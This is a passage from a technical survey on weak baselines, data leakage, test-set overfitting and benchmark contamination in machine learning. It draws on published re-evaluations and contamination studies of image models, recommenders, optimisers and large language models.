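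Another option is to repeat only the most important comparison. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) uses three seeds for its main result and one for everything else. A smaller model may give a rough idea of the noise. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation between three training runs was 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and at most about 0.5 for a 32-billion-parameter one. At the smaller size, the methods ranked in the same order with every seed, so a comparison based on few runs can still be reliable. But noise can vary greatly between tasks. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) reports standard deviations from 0.7 to 6.9 points for the same starting model, so an estimate from mathematics may be useless for programming.

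Reducing the variation between runs can be more efficient than adding runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, describes a set-up that stored the model's numbers less precisely and had about a third of the usual standard deviation between runs, so the same claim needed about seven seeds instead of 56.

Large gains also need fewer runs. By Bjarnason and colleagues' calculation, one run per agent can be enough to detect a ten-point improvement. The objection that repeated runs are too expensive therefore applies mostly to small claimed gains, which need them most. Still, a gain that isn't statistically significant may be real, and a conference that rejected every such result would lose some useful methods. In Bouthillier and colleagues' simulations, requiring an average gain of about two standard deviations missed roughly 90% of meaningful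 improvements. An author who can do only three runs should publish all three scores and say the comparison is unsettled. Other teams can then add their own runs, much as ReproBridge collected five human runs for each score.

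## Weak baselines and leaked test data

A new method may be no better than the old one even if its reported gain is much larger than the variation between runs and anyone with the code can reproduce it. The researchers may have tuned their own method carefully and the baseline hardly at all, or information from the test set may have reached the model. An exact rerun would repeat either fault.

### How tuning changes a comparison

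Researchers usually choose hyperparameters by training a model with many settings and keeping those that do best on a validation set, which is a part of the data they hold back for this purpose. Each attempt requires a training run, so they can make only a limited number of attempts, called the tuning budget.

Suppose Veinwise and its baseline are equally good. Across all the possible settings, the accuracy of each follows the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. The authors try 50 settings for Veinwise and five for the baseline. On average, the best of 50 is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean and the best of five is 1.16 above it, so Veinwise wins by about

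$$(2.25 - 1.16) \times 1.4 \approx 1.5 \text{ points},$$

which is the paper's entire benchmark gain. More seeds would not expose the problem, because the settings the authors found for Veinwise really are better than the ones they found for the baseline. The baseline has equally good settings, but nobody looked for them.

Giving both methods the same budget is fairer, though the winner may then depend on how large the budget is. Imagine a baseline that scores 91.5% with any sensible settings, and a new method that scores 93% with one setting in ten and 88% with the rest. After $k$ random tries, the new method's best score is on average

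$$93 - 5 \times 0.9^k.$$

The new method reaches 90.0% after five settings have been tried and passes the baseline only at the twelfth. A paper that tried ten settings per method would therefore favour the baseline, while one that tried 50 would favour the new method. Each result would be right for a user who tries that many settings, so authors should report how many they tried.

### Re-evaluations from 2017 to 2020

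Several teams have rechecked a field's results, tuning the old methods as carefully as the new ones. The best-known of these studies are fairly old, and other designs have since replaced most of the models they tested.

In 2017, many language models were LSTMs, a 1997 design that reads text in order and carries a memory forward, but researchers had reported better results with newer designs. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared LSTMs with two of these, recurrent highway networks and a design that an automated search had produced. The usual measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. On a standard collection of text, the published figures for models of roughly similar size were 69.0 for an LSTM, 65.4 for a highway network and 64.0 for the automated design.

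Melis and colleagues ran an automatic tuner on all three models, trying about 1,500 settings for one of them. With 24 million parameters each, the LSTM reached a perplexity of 58.3, the automated design 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. All three had improved, but the LSTM had moved from last place to first. On a second collection, earlier researchers had reused settings from the first. Tuning an LSTM on the second collection itself cut its perplexity from 76.3 to 65.9, a bigger improvement than most new designs could offer.

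*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven versions of the generative adversarial network (GAN), then a leading way to generate images, on four datasets. A GAN trains one network to make images and another to tell them from real ones. The researchers used the same network architecture for every version and searched for settings at random. Repeating the work would take almost seven years on a single graphics processor. With enough tuning and restarts, most versions reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper. The ranking also changed with the computing budget for tuning. Lucic and colleagues accept that this test favours methods with fewer settings to tune, but consider that fair because users also have to search for good settings.

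The claimed progress was especially large in metric learning, which trains a model to place similar images close together so that a program can find matches. Papers often reported accuracy more than twice that of the contrastive loss, a training method from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) gave each of 14 methods 50 rounds of automatic tuning and then ten training runs. They measured how often the nearest image was a correct match:

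| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Online products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The newer methods gained three or four points on two datasets and nothing on the third. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the exaggeration to a 2016 paper that implemented the contrastive loss badly, comparing only $N/2$ pairs in each batch of $N$ images. In a batch of 32, that would be 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Most later papers copied the resulting low scores, so a single poor baseline made many new methods look good.

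### Neural networks against simple recommenders

A recommender system suggests films, songs or other items that a user may like. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) searched four leading conferences for papers that proposed neural networks for this task. They found 18, but could reproduce only seven using the original authors' code and data.

They then compared the seven neural methods with much simpler ones. One baseline recommends items similar to those the user already liked, and another recommends the most popular items to everyone. They tried 35 combinations of settings for each baseline that needed tuning, but generally ran the neural methods with the settings reported as best in the original papers. Simple baselines often beat six of the seven neural methods.

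One of the six was Collaborative Memory Networks. On a dataset of consumer reviews, the item the researchers had hidden was among its top five suggestions 42% of the time. Recommending the five most popular items, a baseline the original paper had not tried, succeeded 54% of the time.

Neural collaborative filtering, another of the six, became a baseline for later papers, which could claim progress by beating it. But simple methods had already beaten it on one of its own two datasets, and a well-tuned linear model beat it on the other. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call the result "phantom progress".

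The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple baselines by 10% to 20%. It beat the linear model by up to 5% on some measures, but on others the difference disappeared. The same group extended the work in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) and found that conceptually simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

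These studies show that most of the papers had not provided good evidence that their neural recommenders worked better, though the approach could still work.

### Faster training for language models

Unequal tuning has continued in research on large language models. These models have usually been trained with the optimiser AdamW, a version of Adam. Many researchers have proposed replacements that they say train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Even a small real gain would be valuable, because initial training can account for most of a model's cost.

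Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten of the alternatives against AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on different amounts of text. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimiser's hyperparameters one at a time until no further change helped. They used the patterns they found to set the hyperparameters for the largest models.

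Several earlier papers ran AdamW with settings used to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate could make AdamW twice as fast on a small model. A claimed twofold speed-up could therefore come entirely from a badly tuned baseline.

Giving every optimiser identical settings would not have solved the problem. Weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's internal numbers small, worked best at about 0.6 for an optimiser called Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would have handicapped at least one of them.

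Wen and colleagues measured speed by the amount of text a model needed to reach a given level of performance. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the well-tuned AdamW. The best were about 1.3 times as fast on small models, but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. They also need up to nearly 10% more computation per step, even when programmed well, which could cancel most of a 1.1-fold advantage.

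The timing of the comparison mattered too. Researchers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, and this can change which optimiser is ahead. Someone who compares two half-trained models to save money may pick the wrong optimiser.

The remaining gain is small but may still matter. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese language model, used a variant of Muon, one of the faster alternatives. The shrinking advantage gives reason to doubt that Muon helps much at that size, but the largest model Wen and colleagues tested was far too small to settle the question.

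### Can a re-evaluation be unfair too?

Inventors of a new method can reply that the people re-evaluating it may have tuned it badly. This concern is reasonable, since inventors usually know their own method best, and there is evidence that re-evaluators do sometimes tune methods badly.

Musgrave and colleagues used batches of 32 images for every method, and FastAP, a method from 2019, did poorly. When they repeated the bird test with batches of 256, FastAP improved greatly and caught up with the other methods. They also used the same learning rate for the main network throughout, which may have suited some methods better than others.

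Melis and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up might favour LSTMs, but they think it more likely that the inventors of highway networks had already tuned their design well, leaving less room for improvement. On a third dataset, their larger highway network did slightly worse than the published one, but they trained it for only about a tenth as long, so the inventors could reasonably disregard that comparison.

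A re-evaluation that at least matches the new method's published score has given that method a fair chance, so any change in ranking must come from a better baseline. The highway network's re-evaluation passes this test on the first language dataset, where it lowered the network's perplexity from 65.4 to 62.2. The recommender study also does well here, because it first reproduced the published results and mostly kept the inventors' settings. Its weakness is that it compared each neural method with several simple ones. A simple method might win narrowly by chance, though this can't explain the larger defeats.

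Two careful re-evaluations can also disagree. A team led by Semenov found that an optimiser called Mars beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues, who ran their benchmark at about the same time, found the opposite. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to batch size, the amount of text the models processed at each step. In their most thoroughly tuned experiments, Semenov's team used batches of at most 0.1 million tokens, compared with at least 0.4 million in the other study. Smaller batches give noisier corrections, and Mars is designed to reduce that noise. Both rankings may therefore be correct for the hardware each team had. In larger experiments the batch sizes were more alike, but the teams had searched different ranges of learning rates.

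A re-evaluation is another experiment, with its own budget and choices. It deserves more trust than the original comparison if the researchers tuned both the baseline and the new method and published how they did it, but not just because it came later or reached a more sceptical conclusion.

### How test data reaches a model

Better tuning cannot fix a comparison if the test set has leaked. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leakage into eight types. The paper focuses on scientists who use machine learning to study other subjects, such as disease or war, but the same mistakes occur in machine learning research itself.

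| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Scoring Veinwise on the photographs it learned from |
| Preparing all the data together | Copying photographs of rare diseases to balance the dataset, then splitting it, so that copies land on both sides |
| Selecting features on all the data | Choosing the most informative measurements before the split |
| Duplicates | Having the same photograph in the training and test sets |
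| Illegitimate features | Predicting high blood pressure from whether a patient takes drugs for it |
| Temporal leakage | Testing a forecast on events that happened before some of the training data |
| Related examples | Putting photographs of one plant, or scans of one patient, on both sides |
| Sampling bias | Leaving borderline cases of autism out of the test, although they are the hardest to diagnose |

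Sampling bias does not fit the usual idea of leakage very well, because the model need not learn anything about the test set. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also inflates the score. (With language models, benchmark questions can leak into the training text.)

Selecting features before splitting the data is an easy mistake to make, and it can do a lot of harm. Suppose a researcher has 20 tomato plants, some of them diseased, and 1,000 yes-or-no measurements of each. The measurements are as random as coin flips and unrelated to disease. The researcher picks the measurement that agrees with the diagnosis most often across all 20 plants, and only then splits the plants into ten for training and ten for testing.

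Any one measurement agrees with the diagnosis on at least 17 plants with probability

$$\sum_{k=17}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\frac{1}{2^{20}} \approx 0.0013,$$

so among 1,000 measurements, about 1.3 will do so by luck. There is a 72% chance of finding at least one. If the winner agrees on 17 of the 20 plants, it will be right on an average of 8.5 of the ten test plants, for an accuracy of 85%. On new plants its accuracy would be 50%.

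The correct procedure is to split the plants first and choose a measurement using only the ten training plants. The chosen measurement would probably look even better in training, with nine or ten correct answers, but it would average 50% on the test plants, which is no better than guessing.

Choosing when to stop training is a similar problem. A model's test score goes up and down during training, and Musgrave and colleagues found that most metric-learning papers had no validation set. In many of these papers, researchers checked the test score at regular intervals and reported the highest. They didn't train the model on the test images, but they used those images to choose which version to publish.

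### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan's main case study is about predicting civil war from facts such as a country's income and form of government. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a simple statistical method that gives each fact a weight, but some recent papers reported that more complex models were far better.

Kapoor and Narayanan searched the literature and found 12 papers that tested predictions on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four had leakage, the same four that claimed a clear win for complex models. All four appeared in top political science journals.

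*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), an earlier version of the study, gives detailed scores. In the first of the four papers, David Muchlinski and colleagues compared a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with three logistic regression models. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace, so guessing scores 0.5.

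| Model | Published AUC | Rerun | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression, Hegre and Sambanis | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression, Collier and Hoeffler | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression, Fearon and Laitin | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

The rerun, which repeated the mistake, also put the random forest first. After the correction, it was worse than the best logistic model.

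The leak came from filling in missing values. More than 95% of the values in the test data were missing, and the authors used a program to estimate them. They ran it on the training and test data together, including the labels that marked which cases were wars, so the estimates depended on the answers. For example, the program gave many cases of peace very similar figures for agricultural exports. A random forest can learn that a narrow range of values indicates peace, but logistic regression can't, so the leak helped the random forest more.

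Kapoor and Narayanan also simulated this mistake with synthetic data. As they deleted more values and filled the gaps in the same way, the measured accuracy rose, even though the model had less real information.

Two of the other papers reused the filled-in dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had released, so sharing the data spread the error. One of them was a critique of the original paper. Muchlinski and colleagues revised their code in response to this critique and another, but nobody had noticed the leak, so it remained in the new version.

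The fourth paper had both leakage and a weak baseline. Its model was 99.0% accurate, but it used variables that partly gave away the answer. The baseline, which always predicted peace, was 86.1% accurate. Kapoor and Narayanan tried an equally simple rule, predicting that each country would stay as it was the year before, and it was 97.5% accurate. With the leak removed, none of the paper's models beat that rule.

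These corrections refute the papers' evidence for complex models, but they don't prove that logistic regression is the best way to predict war. A test with 95% of its values missing is weak evidence about any method, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not recommend using such a test.

### How many papers have leakage

The published 2023 study counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. López-Moreno and colleagues cite it for a figure of 648 affected papers, but that figure comes from the project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. The site's table, which the researchers last updated in May 2024, lists 41 reviews covering 30 fields.

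The total depends on what counts as leakage. For instance, the 2022 version of the study counted all 62 papers in a review of radiology, but the website counts only 16 of them. One review of research on predicting court decisions contributes 156 of the 648 papers.

The total is also a poor measure of how common leakage is, because it grows whenever somebody reviews another field. Twenty of the 41 reviews give the number of papers they examined, and together they found problems in 560 of 1,014, or 55%. That share can't be generalized to all of science, since researchers may be more likely to review fields where they suspect trouble, but it does suggest that many more cases remain to be found. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* says the total is probably a vast underestimate, because systematic searches often find leakage in most of the papers they sample.

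Publication in a prestigious journal offers little protection against leakage. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that received more than 600 citations before anyone discovered the leakage.

### What a reviewer could notice

Reviewers can find some of these faults by reading the paper. One widely cited metric-learning paper from 2017 used a stronger image network than its rivals. Before any metric learning, that network found a correct match for 48.7% of bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for the rivals' network. A reviewer who noticed the different network names in the paper could have asked for a fairer comparison.

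Reviewers can also see when a paper leaves out information. The paper on Collaborative Memory Networks reported the best settings for its own method but not how the baselines were tuned. Of the 22 highly cited papers that Gundersen and colleagues studied, six did not give all their settings. A reviewer can ask how many settings the authors tried for each method and how they divided the data.

Other faults appear only in the code or data. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues read the code for two recommender papers and found that it used the test set to decide when to stop training. Musgrave and colleagues found that the code for a 2019 paper froze part of the network, which the paper never mentioned. Freezing it added two points on the bird dataset.

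"Spectral Collaborative Filtering," which introduced the recommender SpectralCF, reported splitting a set of film ratings at random. On the split its authors shared, SpectralCF beat the best simple baseline by about 50%. But popular films dominated that test set far more than they would in a random split. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made their own random splits, SpectralCF did no better overall than recommending the most popular films. They asked SpectralCF's authors about the discrepancy and got no explanation.

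Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have caught the civil-war errors by reading the papers. They want authors to complete a 21-question "model info sheet" to justify their separation of the data, their use of each feature and the match between their test set and their scientific claim. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the sheets would have exposed the errors in all four papers, but they already knew what the errors were. An author who doesn't realise that filling in missing values can leak information might answer the questions confidently. Reviewers would still need the code to check the answers.

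Even with complete code, someone has to run new experiments to find out how well a baseline would have done with settings that nobody tried. Most reproduction projects don't do this. ReproBridge, for example, left baselines out of its sample. The computing power needed varies widely. Wen and colleagues used 128 specialised processors for their comparison, which no conference could expect of a reviewer. The simple recommenders needed only 35 tries each, so the researchers proposing neural methods could easily have tested them before submitting.

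## Whether benchmark gains hold on new data

Careful tuning and a clean split make a comparison fair within one study, but researchers often reuse the same test set in hundreds of studies. Liao and colleagues, who reviewed 107 papers on evaluation problems, call it a failure of internal validity when this reuse makes scores wrong even for new examples of the same kind. External validity concerns whether a gain carries over to other datasets and tasks.

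### How a field can fit a shared test set

Suppose 200 teams spend five years improving on Veinwise, all using the same 4,000 test photographs. Nobody trains on those photographs, but the teams publish only the ideas that raise the score, and each new team builds on them. Some of those ideas will have raised the score only because they suit these particular photographs. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) advises people who run a series of contests to keep several test sets in reserve and retire each one after use.

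In theory, building new models in response to earlier test scores could make later scores much less accurate. If the teams had fixed all $k$ of their models before seeing any scores, the largest error in those scores would grow roughly as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, where $n$ is the number of test photographs. Going from 100 models to 10,000 would raise it by only about 40%. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) explains that when each new model can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$. At that rate, the same increase in models would make the error ten times as large.

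A deliberate attack shows how this can happen. Imagine that the photographs have only two labels, healthy and diseased, and somebody submits 400 sets of coin-flip answers. The luckiest set will score about 52.3%. But the attacker can also reverse every set that scored below 50% and then let all 400 sets vote on each photograph. The expected score of the vote is about

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right) = \Phi(0.25) \approx 60\%,$$

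where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attacker still knows nothing about tomatoes, and would get half of any new photographs right.

Honest researchers don't work like this, and according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), this kind of overfitting is harder on benchmarks with many possible labels. Still, the theory gave people good reason to worry. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a lingering suspicion that modern methods had overfitted to the test sets of the most popular image benchmarks.

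### New test sets for old benchmarks

The direct way to test whether benchmark gains hold on new data is to collect a new test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has tiny images in ten categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

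For CIFAR-10, the researchers took new images from the collection that had supplied the originals, and two team members labelled them. For ImageNet, they downloaded photographs uploaded to the website Flickr at about the same time as the originals. They paid at least ten online workers to judge whether each photograph showed its supposed category. They mixed in some original ImageNet photographs to measure how often workers accepted those, then chose new photographs with similar acceptance rates.

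Every model did worse on the new images:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| New test images | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Fall in accuracy | 3 to 15 points | 11 to 14 points |
| Best model on the old test set | 98.4%, then 95.5% | 82.9%, then 72.2% |
| Gain on new images for each point gained on old ones | 1.69 points | 1.11 points |

A more lenient measure counts a model as correct if the right answer is among its top five guesses. On new data, the best ImageNet model's score on this measure fell by an amount equal to about five years of progress.

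Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Let $L_S$ be a model's error on the old test set and $L_D$ its error on the whole source of such images, and let $S'$ and $D'$ be the new test set and its source. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The change in accuracy between the old and new test images combines the effects of adaptive overfitting, differences in the kind of image, and chance in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 new images, chance should account for no more than about one percentage point.

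To separate overfitting from a difference in the images, they compared older and newer models. The newer ones came after more rounds of selection on the old test set, so overfitting should have hurt them most. In fact the best models lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the top model lost 2.9 points, while one of the early neural networks lost 11. (Part of this is a ceiling effect, because an easy test squeezes the best scores together.)

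The images are a more likely cause. When Recht and colleagues built another ImageNet test set from the photographs that workers had accepted most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. On a set whose acceptance rates matched the original's, it was 11.8 points lower. Both new sets had correct labels and came from the same pool, so a seemingly minor choice about which photographs to keep changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

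A simple model explains how every score can fall while the order stays the same. Suppose each image has a difficulty, which follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each classifier has a skill $s$. If the chance of a correct answer on an image of difficulty $\tau$ is $\Phi(s-\tau)$, the classifier's overall accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

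Harder images raise $\mu$ for every classifier, so all the scores drop but a more skilled classifier stays ahead. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't claim that real images work this way.

The nearly unchanged ranking is probably the best evidence in favour of benchmarks. Someone who used ImageNet to choose between two models usually chose the better one, even though both models scored more than ten points lower on the new photographs. Years of competition on one test set had produced models that were better at the task.

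This evidence is much weaker for small gains. Only 0.4 points separated the first and fourth models on ImageNet, and on the new photographs the fourth rose to first while the first dropped to third. The ranking held for models several points apart, but that is little evidence of whether a gain of 0.3 points would survive. Recht and colleagues also couldn't rule out that overfitting had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

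### Contests with a hidden second test set

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, offers a cleaner test because nobody has to recreate the original data. It normally splits each contest's test set at random into two parts. Contestants can see their scores on the public part during the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. If contestants have overfitted, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

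*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little overfitting. In most of the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, the average public and private scores were within two points of each other, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. An influential earlier paper on the theory, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), had cited Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting.

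Five contests had larger gaps, but all five had unusual data. One contest's data had not been split at random, one used recordings from only seven people, and three had a public or private test set of about 200 examples or fewer. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, and the Veinwise test set has fewer.

The study found signs of mild overfitting among the best submissions, whose two scores differed more often than chance would predict. In the four largest contests, the effect was at most about one point. That would rarely matter to someone using the model, though it could decide a contest or a claim to be the state of the art. The study covered only classification, and Liao and colleagues think overfitting may be worse on benchmarks for predicting quantities.

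In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned models on the test set, which textbooks forbid. They trained 36,000 models, covering eight designs on each of five datasets. For each design, they tried 30 hyperparameter settings at a time, then compared the setting that did best on a validation set with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on three small language datasets.

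When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every design on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on three datasets, and one pair of neighbours swapped places on each of the other two. When they tuned only one design at a time this way, 18 of the 40 overtook a rival. Tuning on the test set therefore does little harm to a ranking if everyone does it equally, but an author who does it only for the new method can easily report a false gain. Fregonara and colleagues chose their settings at random, so they may have underestimated what a researcher could achieve by using each score to choose the next setting.

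### When a language model has seen the questions

Language models have a more serious version of this problem, called contamination, in which the test questions, often with their answers, enter the model's training data. In ordinary test-set reuse, researchers learn only a score from each attempt. The amount of contamination also differs between developers, so it can change rankings as well as inflate scores.

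*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes four routes:

- A developer collects text from the web, including the files in which a benchmark's creators published it.
- The training text includes blog posts, lessons or worked solutions that discuss the questions.
- Examples written for later training resemble the benchmark's questions or copy them.
- Somebody adds the questions on purpose to get a higher score.

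Removing exact copies of benchmark questions from training data doesn't prevent contamination, because paraphrases and translations remain. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that new benchmarks also spread quickly through forums and derivative datasets.

The overlap between benchmark questions and training text can be large. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a widely used collection of training text and classed as contaminated 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, and 32.6% of those in the harder half of ARC, a set of science questions. These figures don't show how much contamination raised scores, because a matching passage may not include the answer, and a model may have been able to answer the question anyway.

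Newly written questions give a better idea of the effect, since a model can't have memorised them. The new questions may simply be harder, though, as the new ImageNet photographs were. It therefore helps to test a second model that has not seen the old questions. If $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ are a model's scores on the two sets, a rough estimate of contamination is

$$(A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}})_{\text{suspect}} - (A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}})_{\text{clean}}.$$

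If a model suspected of contamination scores 12 points lower on new questions and a clean model scores 5 points lower, contamination may account for about 7 of the 12 points. This assumes that the new questions are harder by the same amount for both models, which isn't always true. On the new CIFAR-10 images, for example, weaker models lost more accuracy.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports some of the strongest recent evidence of contamination. One of its experiments used MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 familiar programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The experiment had no uncontaminated model for comparison, so some of the drop may be because the changed tasks are harder. Kimi stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5.

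Kimi-K3.1-Pro also seemed to reproduce rules that it could have learned only from a hidden test. In one task, the agent must harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. The instructions don't give a range for any voice, but when the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. An automatic judge found apparent cases like this in 9 of 63 tasks during normal work, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3.

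The same researchers also tested four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test set with their official answers, reproducing 96.3% of HumanEval's programming problems and 80.1% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and 0.8%.

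The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced question wrong:

| Base model | Original average | With reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first to last in the second column, which assumes that a model would have failed every question it could recite. The column therefore doesn't estimate what ERNIE would have scored without contamination. On GSM8K, the adjustment cuts ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2% because only 19.9% of the questions remain eligible for credit. ERNIE got about 86% of those right. If it had never seen them, contamination would have added only about 5 points to its GSM8K score. But a model that can recite four-fifths of a test set has probably seen the rest too,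 so the true effect could be anywhere from 5 points to the full 74-point drop.

Controlled experiments avoid this uncertainty because the researchers decide what the model sees. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, invented 2,048 small programming tasks that each required choosing one of four values. The tasks contain no clue to the correct value, so a model that hasn't seen the answer can only guess. Singh trained one copy of a model on the answers to half the tasks and another copy on the answers to the other half, then compared the copies on every task. In four combinations of model and programming language, seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The advantage was nearly the same after Singh reworded the tasks. These figures can't be used to correct a released model's benchmark score, because they partly reflect how strongly Singh trained the answers into the models and because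 real benchmark questions can usually be worked out.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that adding three copies of six real benchmark test sets to a model's later training raised its average score from 42.5% to 53.3%. Training on a much larger set of clean examples raised it to 61.2%. Contamination can therefore raise a score by ten points or more, but a high score isn't good evidence of contamination, since training on clean data can raise it even further.

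### Progress on ImageNet and progress elsewhere

A good score on new photographs of the same kind, even without contamination, does not establish external validity. Liao and colleagues distinguish two claims about external validity. The first is that a particular method will also beat its baseline on another problem, and the second is that progress on one benchmark generally goes with progress on another. Few papers offer much evidence for either claim, since over 65% of the 103 papers that Liao and colleagues sampled used three datasets or fewer.

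Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested the broader claim in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* They took 19 image models with ImageNet scores from 57% to 83%, trained each one further on six datasets that experts had assembled for practical purposes, and tuned the settings carefully. The table shows how much the score on each dataset rose for every extra point on ImageNet, among models with ImageNet scores above 70%. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

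| Task | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in cells | 0.29 |
| Naming animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 |
| Detecting skin cancer | 0.05 |
| Identifying diseases of cassava leaves | 0.02 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.01 |
| Classifying land in satellite images | 0.00 |

The cassava task is very similar to Veinwise's. At this rate, a model that scores ten points higher on ImageNet would score 0.2 points higher on cassava leaves.

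Fang and colleagues checked whether newer ImageNet models had failed to improve results because the scores were already as high as possible. On the eye images, they found room to improve. Altering the colours and shapes of the training photographs raised the score by about 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors. The winner of a contest on the same data scored 0.936, compared with 0.896 for Fang and colleagues' best entry.

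When Fang and colleagues included the older and weaker models, higher ImageNet scores did go with better results on these tasks. An earlier study had also found consistent gains on 12 other image datasets, but Fang and colleagues found that all 12 came from the web, like ImageNet. Progress on ImageNet may therefore carry over best to similar images. The slopes above 70% are uncertain because the points are widely scattered around most of the lines.

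### Methods designed for changed conditions

Some researchers try to design methods that work in conditions different from those in training, an approach called domain generalisation. For Veinwise, this would mean training on photographs from several farms and looking for patterns that hold on all of them, in the hope that they also hold on a new farm.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight domain generalization methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training data. They used seven image datasets, tried 20 random settings for each method, and repeated the entire study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training, done carefully, did as well as the best of the eight methods.

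It also beat the best published results on four common datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 points, but on two of them Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier papers had. The controlled comparison is more convincing because every method had the same network and the same number of attempts.

Part of the confusion in earlier work came from how researchers chose their settings. A team preparing for an unknown farm has no photographs from it, so it must choose settings using the farms it knows. Using the new farm's photographs to choose them would be a form of leakage. Some researchers didn't report how they had chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless its inventors specify how to choose its settings.

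### Changes to the Transformer

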